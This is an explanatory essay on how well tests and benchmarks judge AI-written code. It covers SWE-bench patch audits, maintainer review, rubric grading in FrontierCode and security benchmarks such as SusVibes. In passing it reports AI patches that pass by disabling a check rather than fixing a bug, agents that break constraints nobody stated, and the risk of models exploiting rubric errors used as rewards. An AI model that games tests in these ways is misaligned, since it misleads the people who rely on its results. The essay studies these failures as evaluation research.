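They also built PatchDiff, which uses a language model to search for a test on which the AI patch and the human fix behave differently. It found one for 29.6 percent of passing patches. A difference isn't necessarily an error, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6 percent certainly wrong. They estimate that about 11 percent of all passing patches were incorrect, which inflated the tools' scores by a little over 6 percentage points.

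One of their examples shows how a patch can pass the tests without fixing the underlying bug. In SymPy, creating a point in a certain mode raised an error about imaginary coordinates even when there were none. The human fix corrected the check, but the AI patch took the kind of shortcut Timbs had in mind and switched the check off in that mode. This removed the false error, but SymPy then accepted imaginary coordinates too.

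*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the highest estimate. Its method resembles mutation testing, with a language model writing the mutants. The model first writes tests for lines near the fix that no test runs. It then writes plausible but wrong versions of the human fix that still pass, and adds tests to catch them. The researchers strengthened the tests for half of SWE-bench Verified this way and re-graded 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8 percent. The top agent fell to fifth place, as its score dropped from 78.8 to 62.2 percent.

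Whether all 2,184 patches are wrong depends on whether the new tests are fair. Yu and colleagues took precautions. For example, they loosened a test if it failed a version that three models had voted equivalent to the human fix. But their main example is debatable. The issue asks for a change in how Django passes a database password to another program. The human fix converts the password to text first, and 25 AI patches don't, so they fail if someone has set the password as a number. A careful engineer would probably handle that case, but Yu and colleagues' summary of the issue doesn't mention it. OpenAI called tests "wide" when they check for something the issue doesn't mention.

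The estimates of 11 and 20 percent come from different agents and different standards, so the gap between them doesn't mean that patches got worse. In both cases, a stricter check found more errors among patches that had passed. A reasonable reading is that between a tenth and a fifth of the passing SWE-bench Verified patches in these samples did the wrong thing in some situation.

### What maintainers would merge

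All of these studies assess the code's behaviour, but in March 2026 METR, which helped develop MirrorCode, published a study of whether project maintainers would accept the code. It recruited four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects: two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, covering 95 tasks and five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They either accepted each one or requested changes and gave a main reason. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written it.

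Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR also had the maintainers review 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted 68 percent. METR treated this as the best achievable rate and divided the AI results by it, so a model with 34 percent of its patches accepted would score 50 percent. The maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points below those from the automatic tests with this adjustment, and 35 points below without it. METR concludes that even after the adjustment, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

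The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches. Some patches didn't resolve the issue, some broke other code, and some worked but were poor in quality, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Only in the first two cases had the tests accepted code that behaved wrongly. The mix of reasons also varied by model. The share of acceptable patches hardly rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, but the unacceptable ones failed the tests less often and more often passed them with poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on quality, while GPT-5 was considerably weaker on it than the Anthropic models.

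METR also tested whether the gap is growing. Scores from the tests rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than scores from maintainers, but the standard error was 5.5 points, so the difference isn't significant at the usual 5 percent level. When METR kept only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend. The gap itself remained in this and several other checks.

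The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the automatic tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audits, but OpenAI had selected tasks that a strong model kept failing. Maintainers also apply a higher standard, so they may reject a patch that behaves correctly but failed an unfair test. And 27 issues are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

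METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, because they had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. It thinks better prompting might fix many of the problems. The maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks, on old issues whose human fixes they might have recognised. They also ignored the usual requirement that contributors supply tests, which favoured the AI patches. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and several generations have followed it, so the figure of one half may no longer hold. The study does show that, for these models, the benchmark score was a poor estimate of how much code a project would accept.

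### Whether AI-written tests help

If thin test suites are the problem, AI could write more tests. The results of two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on whether those tests would be any good.

*The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (Leith, 2026) compared tests from Django and the data library Pandas with those of Extractor, a tool that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from scratch over several weeks under Leith's direction. Claude mostly decided for itself when to add a test. Leith first undid the code change that accompanied each test and checked whether the test then failed. It did for 96.6 percent of Claude's tests, 97.7 percent of Django's and 95.4 percent of Pandas's. Any test of a brand-new function easily meets this standard, because removing the function makes the test fail. Leith then planted small faults in the changed lines. Claude's tests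 caught 53 percent of them, Django's 48 percent and Pandas's 45 percent.

AI agents also graded the design of each test, and a person confirmed the worst cases. They found critical flaws in only 12 tests: 2.0 percent of Claude's, 1.5 percent of Django's and 0.3 percent of Pandas's.

In *VibeCheck*, Tabassum, Intesum and colleagues (2026) found much worse results. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5, alone and inside three coding tools, write tests for 15 finished student projects. Between 62 and 93 percent of the test files had weak assertions, meaning checks that would miss wrong behaviour, and 83 to 99 percent were missing test cases. One test was supposed to confirm that approving a non-existent item raises an error, but it only inspected the error if there was one, so it passed when no error was raised.

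Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counted. Leith scored individual tests, while Tabassum and colleagues counted a file as affected if it had even one weak assertion, and their files averaged between about 12 and 34 tests. The same reviewers gave the files average marks of 3.4 to 4.4 out of 5 for assertion strength, which doesn't suggest near-universal failure. Those reviewers were AI agents built on the model that had written the tests. They were told to be strict, and no person checked their marks. Few test files cover every case, so "missing cases" would probably be common in human work too. *VibeCheck* had no human-written tests for comparison, so it can't show that Claude's tests were worse than a person's.

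The models and working conditions also differed. In Leith's study, Claude wrote tests while building the program, but in *VibeCheck* it added them afterwards to somebody else's code, following a single general instruction. The model version also seems to matter in Leith's data. In Quay, a project maintained by Red Hat, 10.3 percent of tests by Claude Opus 4.5 and earlier models had critical flaws, compared with 3.7 percent for later ones. On the narrow question of whether Claude can write Python tests as well as people do, Leith's evidence is better than *VibeCheck*'s, though it covers only one language and one family of models. Matching people is a modest standard, because individual tests by Claude or people missed around half of the planted faults.

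Unlike the two studies above, *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how well AI-written tests separate right patches from wrong ones. Lu and colleagues had AI agents write tests for 619 issues, then ran those tests on 82,579 patches from coding agents. GPT-5.6-sol's tests rejected 89 percent of the wrong patches but accepted only 50 percent of the right ones. Claude Opus 4.8's tests rejected 74 percent of the wrong patches and accepted 76 percent of the right ones. GPT-5.6-sol also had the highest rate of complete success. On 9.2 percent of the issues, its tests failed on the original bug, passed on the human fix and classified every patch correctly. That is a severe standard, because each issue had more than 130 patches on average, and Lu and colleagues had removed issues that most agents found easy.

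Putting these averages into the formula gives a rough estimate of how often a patch that passes is correct. If 20 percent of all patches are correct, about 52 percent of those that pass GPT-5.6-sol's tests will be correct, and about 42 percent of those that pass Claude Opus 4.8's. A pass from GPT-5.6-sol's stricter tests is slightly more trustworthy, but those tests also reject half of the correct patches.

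These results look poor beside those of UTBoost and SWE-ABS, which also used AI-written tests. Those projects did better because they had the human fix as an oracle and could run the new tests on it to see what the right behaviour was. An agent working from the issue alone has to decide that for itself.

Even the labels in *SWEPatchTest* depend on such decisions, because a "right" patch there is one that passes the project's official tests. One issue concerns Caddy, a web server that failed to start when its configuration listed several default addresses. The issue doesn't specify the order of the addresses or what should happen when the list is empty. The official tests check the order, but GPT-5.6-sol's tests didn't, so they accepted a patch labelled wrong. GPT-5.6-sol's tests also required an error when the list was empty, which the official tests don't, so they rejected a patch labelled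 right.

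## Whether the software does what its users need

Testers take their expected results from a requirement, so if the requirement is wrong or incomplete, the tests will be too. Suppose a customer of the bank presses "Pay" to send 30, sees nothing happen because the page is slow, and presses it again. The program calls `transfer` twice, and the balance falls from 100 to 70 and then to 40. Both calls meet the specification. Nobody told the programmer that a customer who presses twice should pay only once, so nobody wrote a test for it.

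More testing against the same specification wouldn't reveal the problem. The double payment would even satisfy the relation between runs in the earlier table of oracles, because moving 30 twice should have the same effect as moving 60. The function can't solve the problem by itself, since the customer might have intended a second payment of 30. A common solution is for the page to give each payment its own identifier, so that the bank can ignore one it has already processed. `transfer` then needs a fourth argument. If that argument is compulsory, the three original tests will fail on the corrected function, because they supply only three arguments.

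A requirement can also be explicit and wrong. For example, a bank may need to limit transfers to 1,000 a day per customer, but the specification sets that limit per account. Software that follows the specification will then pass every test, even though it lets a customer with three accounts send 3,000 a day.

### Requirements errors in spacecraft software

In 1993, Robyn Lutz of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory published a study of errors that engineers had found during integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft, when they ran the parts of the software together. A later summary of her paper, *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), reports that 87 of the Voyager errors and 122 of the Galileo errors were safety-related, meaning they had "potentially significant or catastrophic effects". Lutz found that these errors arose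 most often because the documented requirements differed from what the system needed to work, or because someone had misunderstood how the software interacted with the rest of the spacecraft.

The study's timing affects how far this result generalises. Programmers had presumably removed many ordinary coding mistakes before integration, so requirements errors would make up a larger share of what remained. Engineers found all of these errors by testing before the spacecraft flew, though Lutz could count only the errors that somebody noticed. A test of the whole system can expose a wrong requirement because the other components respond to what the software actually does, regardless of its specification.

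Lutz and Mikulski (2004) report in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* that engineers working on complicated, highly interactive or embedded systems continue to learn what the software must do "into deployment and beyond". A test suite written at the start of such a project therefore could not be complete.

### Whether coding agents ask about what is missing

*RealSWE* (2026), a study of how coding agents handle realistic requests, advises users to state the desired behaviour when they report a bug and the motivation when they request a feature. It suggests that users leave this information out because they don't realise it matters or are unsure of it themselves. A programmer or agent who notices a gap can recover a forgotten detail by asking, but a user who hasn't decided how the program should behave can't answer yet.

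Asking users for missing information can help agents a great deal. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) removed information from the issues in SWE-bench Verified and let agents question a simulated user. The agents performed up to 74 percent better when they could ask questions than when they could not.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on bigger jobs, adapted from 100 projects on the freelancing site Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. An agent receives an incomplete request and can ask unlimited questions of a second model, which plays the client and has the complete requirements. The agent then builds the software without further help, and a task counts as solved only if the result passes every hidden test. GPT-6 Astra did best, solving 67 percent of the tasks. The study also measured how two weaker models' results changed with the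 information available.

| Information available | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete request only | 6% | 5% |
| Request and answers to the agent's questions | 49% | 39% |
| Complete requirements | 75% | 71% |

The bottom row shows that these models failed about a quarter of the tasks even when they had all the requirements. The top row probably exaggerates the value of asking questions, because the details an agent had to obtain included how the tests would start the program and what form its output should take. A useful program could therefore fail for having the wrong interface, as in the underspecified benchmark tasks described earlier. The gap between the lower two rows is more informative, because the agents could have closed it by asking better questions. They seldom misunderstood the answers. When the researchers later quizzed the agents about initially hidden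 requirements that the client had fully explained, the nine models in the main comparison got between 2.8 and 6.4 percent of them wrong.

The agents in *SWE-Clar* were instructed to ask, so the paper doesn't show whether they notice gaps unprompted. The simulated client also knew every requirement from the start, unlike Lutz and Mikulski's engineers. In the real conversations behind the tasks, clients added requirements after the initial request. On average, 69 percent of these additions came in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest came later, perhaps after the freelancer had begun building.

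Two other studies suggest that agents notice some kinds of gaps much more readily than others. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave agents unclear instructions for maintaining computer systems. The agents asked more questions when it was less clear which item the user meant, such as which of several failed workspaces to delete, but not when the user's intention was vaguer or a mistake could do more damage. The paper's explanation is that an agent can see the candidate items and ask which one is meant, whereas a vague intention gives it nothing specific to ask about. One model also asked three times as often in OpenAI's Codex as in another coding tool, possibly because Codex gives it an explicit way to question the user.

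*AM-Bench* (2026) compared requests that lacked a goal with requests that lacked a constraint, meaning a limit on how the agent may do the job. When the goal was missing, 80 percent of runs stopped before finishing and broke no rules. When a constraint was missing, agents tended to carry on. In a task that involved creating a storage bucket, 49 of 60 such runs finished but violated the missing constraint, and none succeeded. The agents had never seen the constraint, but they could have checked whether there was one.

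The double payment is a gap of this kind. A request to add a "Pay" button looks complete, and an agent can finish the job without considering a second click. Telling agents to ask about everything isn't a good solution. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that extra questions can waste the user's effort without improving the result, because they also bring in irrelevant or unusable information.

### How FrontierCode grades a patch

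FrontierCode is a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. It tries to check whether code meets requirements that the task description leaves out, by automating the kind of judgement METR obtained from maintainers. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the original version, which has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. Maintainers of those projects wrote the tasks, with descriptions about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro. An agent also gets the project's general guidelines on testing and style, and must infer any other requirements from the code, as a human contributor would.

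Each task has a rubric, a list of criteria for grading the patch. Some criteria are blocking, meaning that a maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that failed one. A patch that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. A patch that meets every blocking criterion passes, and its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it satisfies, including optional ones such as readability.

Hidden tests check behaviour, and ordinary commands check that the project still builds and follows its formatting rules. FrontierCode adds four less usual checks.

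**Adapted tests.** A language model edits the tests, or sometimes the application code, to fit the submitted patch before the tests run. This is meant to avoid false rejections like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench. For example, if an agent named its function `move_money` instead of `transfer`, the model would change the name in the test. The method relies on the model changing only incidental details, because changing an expected balance from 70 to 40 would make a correct test wrong.

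The agent must also write tests, and these must fail when the grader runs them on the code from before the patch, because a test that passes on the broken code doesn't detect the bug. Leith used the same check on Claude's tests, and tests of brand-new functions satisfy it just as easily here.

The grader can limit which files a patch changes and how many lines it adds. A model can also check whether the changes stay within, say, a single function. These limits penalise an agent that rewrites unrelated code while fixing a small bug.

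A language model grades the patch against a written criterion for qualities that are hard to reduce to a test, such as readability or a project's preferred design. The patch's grade must reach a set threshold.

One published example involves a C++ tool for working with JSON schemas, which are descriptions of how data should be structured. The agent must create a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning that the program prints. Some warnings have several lines, and the maintainer wants the whole message to go through the new function:

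```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n"
              << "second line\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through it:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr << "second line\n";
```

`LOG_WARNING` currently writes to `std::cerr`, the standard channel for error messages, so both versions print the same text in the same place and a test that compares output can't distinguish them. But if someone later changed `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, the second version would put the first line of each warning in the file and leave the rest on the screen. The maintainer made this a blocking criterion, so the patch scores zero. That is harsh for code that works today, though the task did require all warnings to use the function. A rubric can therefore cover a need that tests miss, but in this case the need is a future maintainer's more than a user's.

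### Thoroughness

The current version, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), comes closer to covering users' unstated needs by putting more weight on what it calls thoroughness. The thoroughness criteria cover correct behaviour that the description doesn't mention but that an agent could reasonably infer from the instructions and the existing code. For example, if a user reports a bug in one part of a program and the same bug exists in a parallel part, a thorough agent fixes both.

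The double payment might qualify, depending on the bank's code. If card payments already used identifiers to block duplicates, a maintainer could fairly expect an agent to notice and do the same for transfers. If nothing in the code or the request hinted at the problem, the criterion would be unfair by this definition. The rubric's author would also have to think of the problem, because a thoroughness criterion has to be written in the rubric even though the agent isn't told about it.

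Even experts overlook such things. In 80 percent of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, the reference solution differs from the pull request the project originally merged, up from 60 percent in version 1.0. Cognition's audits often found subtle edge cases in the original solutions, and in one of them an AI agent discovered a security vulnerability, which Cognition reported to the project. The maintainers' rubrics are therefore better than their first judgement, but further audits may find more problems.

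### Scores by version

Cognition has released three versions of FrontierCode since June 2026. Version 1.0 had three overlapping sets of tasks, so a model received three scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that version 1.1 kept two of the sets and gave zero to any run that used the internet unfairly, such as by looking up the solution. Version 2.0 followed on October 27. According to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic later reported a higher score for Claude Fable 5.2.

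| Version | Best model in the comparison | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 50 hardest tasks (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.4% |
| 1.0, 100 hardest tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.3% |
| 1.0, all 150 tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.8% |
| 1.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% |
| 2.0 (October 2026) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% |
| 2.0 (November 2026) | Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% |

These rows don't form a single trend, because Claude Opus 5.5's score fell when the benchmark changed, not because the model got worse. Version 2.0 draws on 55 percent more projects than version 1.1 and has 43 percent more blocking criteria, and its reference solutions change 89 percent more lines of code on average. The new version also affected models unequally. GPT-6 Astra fell from 53.3 to 42.8 percent, while SWE-2 fell from 50.0 to 23.9 percent and dropped from third to sixth among the eight models that Cognition compared. Version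 2.0 evidently tests something that version 1.1 tested less, but the new tasks, stricter criteria and larger changes were all introduced together, so it's impossible to tell from the scores which of them was responsible.

Comparisons within a version also need some care. In Anthropic's figures, Claude Fable 5.2 ran at a higher effort setting than Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 41.1 percent. But more effort doesn't always raise the score. Franzen reports that Fable's highest setting cost an average of $44.70 per task and scored lower than the setting below it.

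A score of 45.5 percent also doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 45.5 percent of the patches. The pass rate must be at least as high as the score, because a patch that clears the blocking criteria counts fully towards the pass rate but may lose part of its score on optional criteria.

Cognition has a commercial interest in the results because it sells Devin. It introduced version 2.0 by saying that its experience with Devin suggests such work is "far from solved". It also keeps the tasks private, which is a sensible way to stop models from training on them. But this prevents outsiders from checking whether the criteria are fair, a check that outsiders did carry out for SWE-bench.

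### What rubrics cost and how far to trust them

The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. For the 150 tasks in version 1.0, that is over 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. Much of that time went into trying to make the rubric misgrade solutions. Each author wrote a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution to see whether it would pass, and a valid but unusual one to see whether it would fail. The author then wrote four more solutions of varying quality to check that the rubric spread out their scores properly. Each rubric can grade any number of attempts, but only at one task.

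Lu, Pan and colleagues cite an 81 percent reduction in errors as evidence that this effort paid off, but they describe the figure inconsistently. In one place they say the rate of false acceptances is 81 percent lower than SWE-bench Pro's, and in another they say there are 81 percent fewer misclassifications of both kinds than in "other leading benchmarks". The figure comes from an analysis of agents' attempts, but they don't explain who decided which verdicts were wrong.

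They also don't report how often the model judges agree with maintainers, which is the most important number for this part of the grading. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* does report agreement for a model that judges agents' behaviour rather than code. People who couldn't see the model's verdicts classified 100 cases in which an agent had taken no action, and decided that the agent had asked a question in 51. The model agreed on 45 of those, or 88 percent, and classified the other six as refusals. Telling a question from a refusal is probably easier than deciding whether code follows a project's conventions, so a model judging code may agree with people less often.

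It is unrealistic to expect a model judge's verdicts to match people's perfectly, because people also disagree with each other. The maintainers in METR's study disagreed with some of their own projects' past decisions. Verdicts that matched one maintainer's exactly would still differ from other maintainers'.

Small error rates add up when a patch has to clear several criteria. If each of k criteria wrongly rejects a good patch with probability e, and the errors are independent, then:

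chance that a good patch passes = (1 − e)^k

With an error rate of 5 percent per criterion, a good patch has a 70 percent chance of passing seven blocking criteria and a 60 percent chance of passing ten. FrontierCode may wrongly reject far fewer good patches than this, because it grades as much as it can with ordinary tests, which give more consistent results. Even so, such errors could lower scores on a version with 43 percent more blocking criteria, even if the patches were equally good. These errors matter more if a company uses a rubric as a training reward, because a model can learn to exploit them.

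### Experiments on real users

A rubric records what an expert thinks people need. The remaining check is to release the software and see how people use it. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns some users to the current version and others to a changed one, then compares the two groups on a chosen measure. The bank could show half its customers a "Pay" button that switches off after one click, and count how many customers in each group request a refund for a duplicate payment. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be due to chance must be caused by the button.

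*Online Experimentation at Microsoft*, by Kohavi, Crook and colleagues, reports that only about a third of the ideas tested in such experiments at the company improved the measure they were meant to improve. About another third made no statistically significant difference, and the rest made things worse. In figures from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, the share that succeeded was less than a third across Microsoft and lower still at Bing, where years of tuning had left less to improve.

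Professionals had considered these ideas worth building, and presumably most of the code worked as intended, so the result is good evidence that software can meet its specification without achieving its purpose. But the experiments mostly tested changes to products that already worked well, and some ideas may have had benefits that were too small to detect or that the chosen measure didn't cover, so the result doesn't show that two thirds of all software is useless.

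Detecting small effects takes a lot of users. A common rule of thumb for the number needed in each group is:

n ≈ 16σ² / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting and σ² is the variance of the measure, which for a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is p(1 − p). With this many users in each group, the experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If one customer in 1,000 pays twice by accident, the bank needs about 64,000 customers per group to detect that the new button halves the problem. To detect whether a new page raises the share of visitors who open a savings account from 5 to 5.1 percent, it needs about 760,000 per group. Large companies can run experiments of this size. Bing showed each version to between 100,000 and several million users, sometimes tens of millions, and had 300 to 500 experiments running at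 any time, according to a presentation by Dmitriev (2016), who worked on them at Microsoft. Experiments also take much longer than unit tests, which often finish in less than a second. Most experiments lasted a week or two, according to Kohavi's *Lessons from Running A/B/n Tests for 12 years*.

An A/B test also measures what users do, which isn't always what they need, so someone still has to decide what counts as success. A search engine might count searches per person as a sign that people like it, but worse results can raise that number by making people search again. Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues (2017), in *A Dirty Dozen*, describe twelve common ways of misreading such measures and warn that having good ones isn't enough.

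Many developers can't use this check because they have too few users or systems to compare. With 250 customers in each group, the share opening a savings account would have to rise from 5 percent to more than 10 percent for the bank to reliably detect the change. The engineers responsible for Galileo had only one spacecraft, so they couldn't compare groups at all.

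## Whether the code is secure

The `transfer` function also has a security fault because it never checks that the person moving the money owns the source account. All three original tests pass because they only check that the right amounts end up in the right accounts, which happens whoever makes the transfer. The function can't check ownership itself because it doesn't receive the caller's identity. Some other part of the bank's program has to do it, and no test of `transfer` alone can establish whether it does.

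Functional requirements describe what a program must do, while security requirements usually describe what must never happen, whatever input anyone sends. For example, a customer's balance must never fall without that customer's permission.

An ordinary bug matters roughly in proportion to how often users run into it. Suppose one input in a billion triggers a fault. A million random tests have about a one in 1,000 chance of triggering it, and so do a million ordinary uses, but an attacker who has found the fault can trigger it every time.

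Once someone thinks of the ownership rule, testing a single case is easy. The tester logs in as one customer, requests a transfer from another customer's account and checks that the program refuses. But the bank may also move money through a phone app, scheduled payments and a refund screen for staff, and the rule has to hold in all of them.

### What an exploit proves

An exploit is an input or a series of actions that makes a program break a security requirement. A working exploit proves that the program has a flaw, and other people can confirm this by running it again. A failed search for exploits shows only that one searcher found none with the methods and time available. Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence applies especially to security, because attackers deliberately look for cases that the testers left out.

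How reassuring a failed search is depends on how likely a flaw was to begin with. If p is the probability that a program has a flaw, and r is the probability that the search would find one if it did, then after a search that finds nothing:

chance that the program still has a flaw = p(1 − r) / (1 − pr)

Suppose a search catches 80 percent of flawed programs. If 10 percent of programs like this one have a flaw, a clean result lowers the chance that this one does to about 2 percent. If 90 percent have a flaw, the chance is still 64 percent after a clean result. The search's catch rate is hard to estimate, because the flaws it missed can only be counted by finding them some other way.

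Security benchmarks have the same limitation, so a "secure" result means only that the code withstood the particular attacks in the tests.

### Secrets and pairs of runs

Some security faults don't show up in any single run. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, in which an AI agent rewrote the function that checks passwords. Some accounts have no usable password, and the agent's version rejected login attempts on them immediately. Django's secure version runs a fake check first, so that the rejection takes about as long as any other. Both versions give the right answer, but with the agent's version, someone who times the replies can tell these accounts from usernames that don't exist, and so learn which usernames are real.

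A fast rejection is harmless by itself, because the leak is the difference in timing between runs. If every rejection were equally fast, the timing would reveal nothing.

The computer scientists Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider named requirements of this kind hyperproperties. An ordinary property, such as "the source account never gains money", is true or false of each run, whereas a hyperproperty is true or false of the whole set of runs that a program can produce. A simple version of the rule that secrets must not leak compares any two runs, a and b:

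if public inputs(a) = public inputs(b), then visible results(a) = visible results(b)

The secrets may differ between the two runs. In the Django example, the public inputs are the submitted username and password, and the secret is whether the account exists. The visible results include the response time. Real programs need exceptions to this rule, since a login page has to reveal whether a password was correct.

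Testers can check pairs of runs, much as metamorphic testing does, and one pair that breaks the rule proves a leak. But the 2^128 inputs in the earlier calculation for `transfer` form about 2^255 pairs. Response times also vary for reasons other than a leak, so the tester has to repeat each measurement many times. And someone must first decide what counts as visible, because a test that compared only the text of the replies would accept the agent's version.

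### What automatic tools catch and miss

A static analyzer examines code without running it. One common kind traces whether untrusted data can reach a sensitive operation, such as a database command, without passing through a safety check. It can cover code that no test runs, but it also produces false alarms. It probably wouldn't flag `transfer`, because the code doesn't specify who is allowed to move the money.

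Memory-error detectors are mainly for languages such as C and C++, in which a faulty program can read or overwrite memory outside the space reserved for its data. The detector monitors the program as it runs and reports these errors when they happen. Its reports are rarely false alarms, but it catches only errors that occur during the runs it monitors, so engineers often combine detectors with fuzzing. A missing ownership check doesn't cause a memory error, so a detector wouldn't report it.

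Engineers can also turn a known attack into a test. The test reliably stops the old flaw from returning, but it may not detect a different flaw in the same code.

*SecureVibeBench*, a benchmark for AI models, combines functional tests with static and dynamic security checks on 105 tasks in C and C++. The best agent produced code that was both correct and secure for 23.8 percent of the tasks.

BaxBench, from early 2025, relies on attacks that experts designed in advance. A model writes the back end of a web application, the part that runs on the server and handles users' data. The benchmark tests whether the program works and then tries the attacks on it. The attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs. The true share of insecure programs could be higher, because other attacks might have succeeded against the rest. Zhao and colleagues note that the benchmark covers only 13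 types of weakness.

### SusVibes

SusVibes, a benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, is about vibe coding, in which a person describes the desired software to an AI agent and hardly reviews the code. Its 186 tasks come from 100 open-source Python projects and cover 79 types of weakness from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue. Each task is based on a feature that programmers first wrote with a security flaw and later fixed.

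Zhao and colleagues returned each project to its state before the fix and had an AI agent delete the flawed feature. Another agent wrote a request for the missing feature without mentioning security. The agent being tested then has to write the feature again. The projects average 236,000 lines of code, and the reference solutions average 175 lines.

Each task has two sets of tests. The functional tests, about 67 per task on average, come from the version before the fix, and the security tests, averaging 3.5, come from the fix. Zhao and colleagues kept a task only if the flawed human version passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, and the fixed version passed both. Every task therefore includes insecure code that passes the functional tests. The researchers also reviewed all the security tests by hand and revised those that required a particular implementation.

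The researchers tested four models in three agent frameworks, which are the programs that let a model read files, edit code and run commands. Claude 4 Sonnet in the SWE-agent framework wrote working solutions for 57.0 percent of the tasks, the most of any combination, but its solutions both worked and passed the security tests on only 11.8 percent. About four in five of its working solutions therefore failed the security tests. Gemini 3 Pro in the same framework had the highest share of tasks with a solution that was both working and secure, at 12.9 percent, although it wrote working solutions for only 37.1 percent.

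The benchmark's tasks all involve features that a person once got wrong, so the original programmers would have scored zero for security. The results therefore don't mean that four in five working AI-written programs are insecure, and they can't show whether agents write less secure code than people. They do show that a good functional score is a poor guide to security.

Zhao and colleagues also tried giving Claude 4 Sonnet hints.

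| Instruction to the agent | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder about security | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| Choose the likely weaknesses from a list, then write the code | 50.0% | 14.5% |
| Avoid the type of weakness that the task tests for | 55.4% | 15.1% |

Telling the agent which type of weakness to avoid raised the number of secure solutions from 22 to 28, a difference that could be due to chance. When the agent chose the types itself, it picked about seven per task, although most tasks had only one, and it often missed the right one. Some previously secure solutions also stopped working. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent may have concentrated on security and overlooked other requirements.

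### Newer models on the same tasks

Endor Labs, which sells code security tools, has run newer agents on an earlier, 200-task version of SusVibes. According to the company's *Is AI coding safe?*, it first repeated four of the original evaluations and got broadly similar scores. The table combines figures from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* and its later posts.

| Agent and model | Tested in 2026 | Working | Working and secure |
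|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | February | 55.3% | 7.8% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | April | 84.9% | 24.0% |
| Cursor, Claude Fable 5 | June | 72.6% | 29% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | September | 82.1% | 34.1% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 87.2% | 36.9% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 64.8% | 36.9% |

Security has clearly improved, but even with Claude Fable 5.1, only 42 percent of working solutions were secure. The score also depends on the software around the model. *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 29 percent in Cursor but only 19.6 percent in Claude Code.

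Claude Fable 5.2's low functional score is misleading. Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* explains that the company removed 63 solutions because the model had recalled the real fix from its training data. In *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026), removing recalled solutions also lowers Claude Opus 5's security score from 46.4 to 32.4 percent. A recalled fix protects users as well as an original one, but it isn't evidence that the model can avoid an unpublished flaw.

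Security tests can also reject valid solutions, a problem OpenAI found in SWE-bench. Endor Labs leaves a few tasks out of its scores because their tests require details that an agent is extremely unlikely to guess (Compagna, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*).

One of Claude Fable 5.1's successes involved a missing access check. Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices, once let anyone on the network read its error log, which could contain sensitive data. The original code served the log as an ordinary file, which didn't require a login. Claude Fable 5.1 read the file-handling code, noticed the problem and wrote a version that required a login. Compagna reports that no other combination of agent and model on the company's leaderboard had solved this task securely.

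Without hidden security tests, a maintainer can't easily separate the secure solutions from the insecure ones. Haynes (2026) estimates in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* that human review of the patches from one run of the benchmark would cost about $7,800, because someone would have to read them all. Haynes also writes for Endor Labs, which benefits if customers worry about this.

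Another security company, Veracode, reports almost no progress. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%*, Veracode tested more than 100 models over four rounds. Their average security pass rate rose only from 55 to 56 percent, although nearly all the code compiled. But an average over so many models can stay flat while the best ones improve, as Endor Labs' results suggest they did. Compiling is also a much lower standard than passing functional tests, so these figures don't show how often working code was insecure.

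### Applications that are already online

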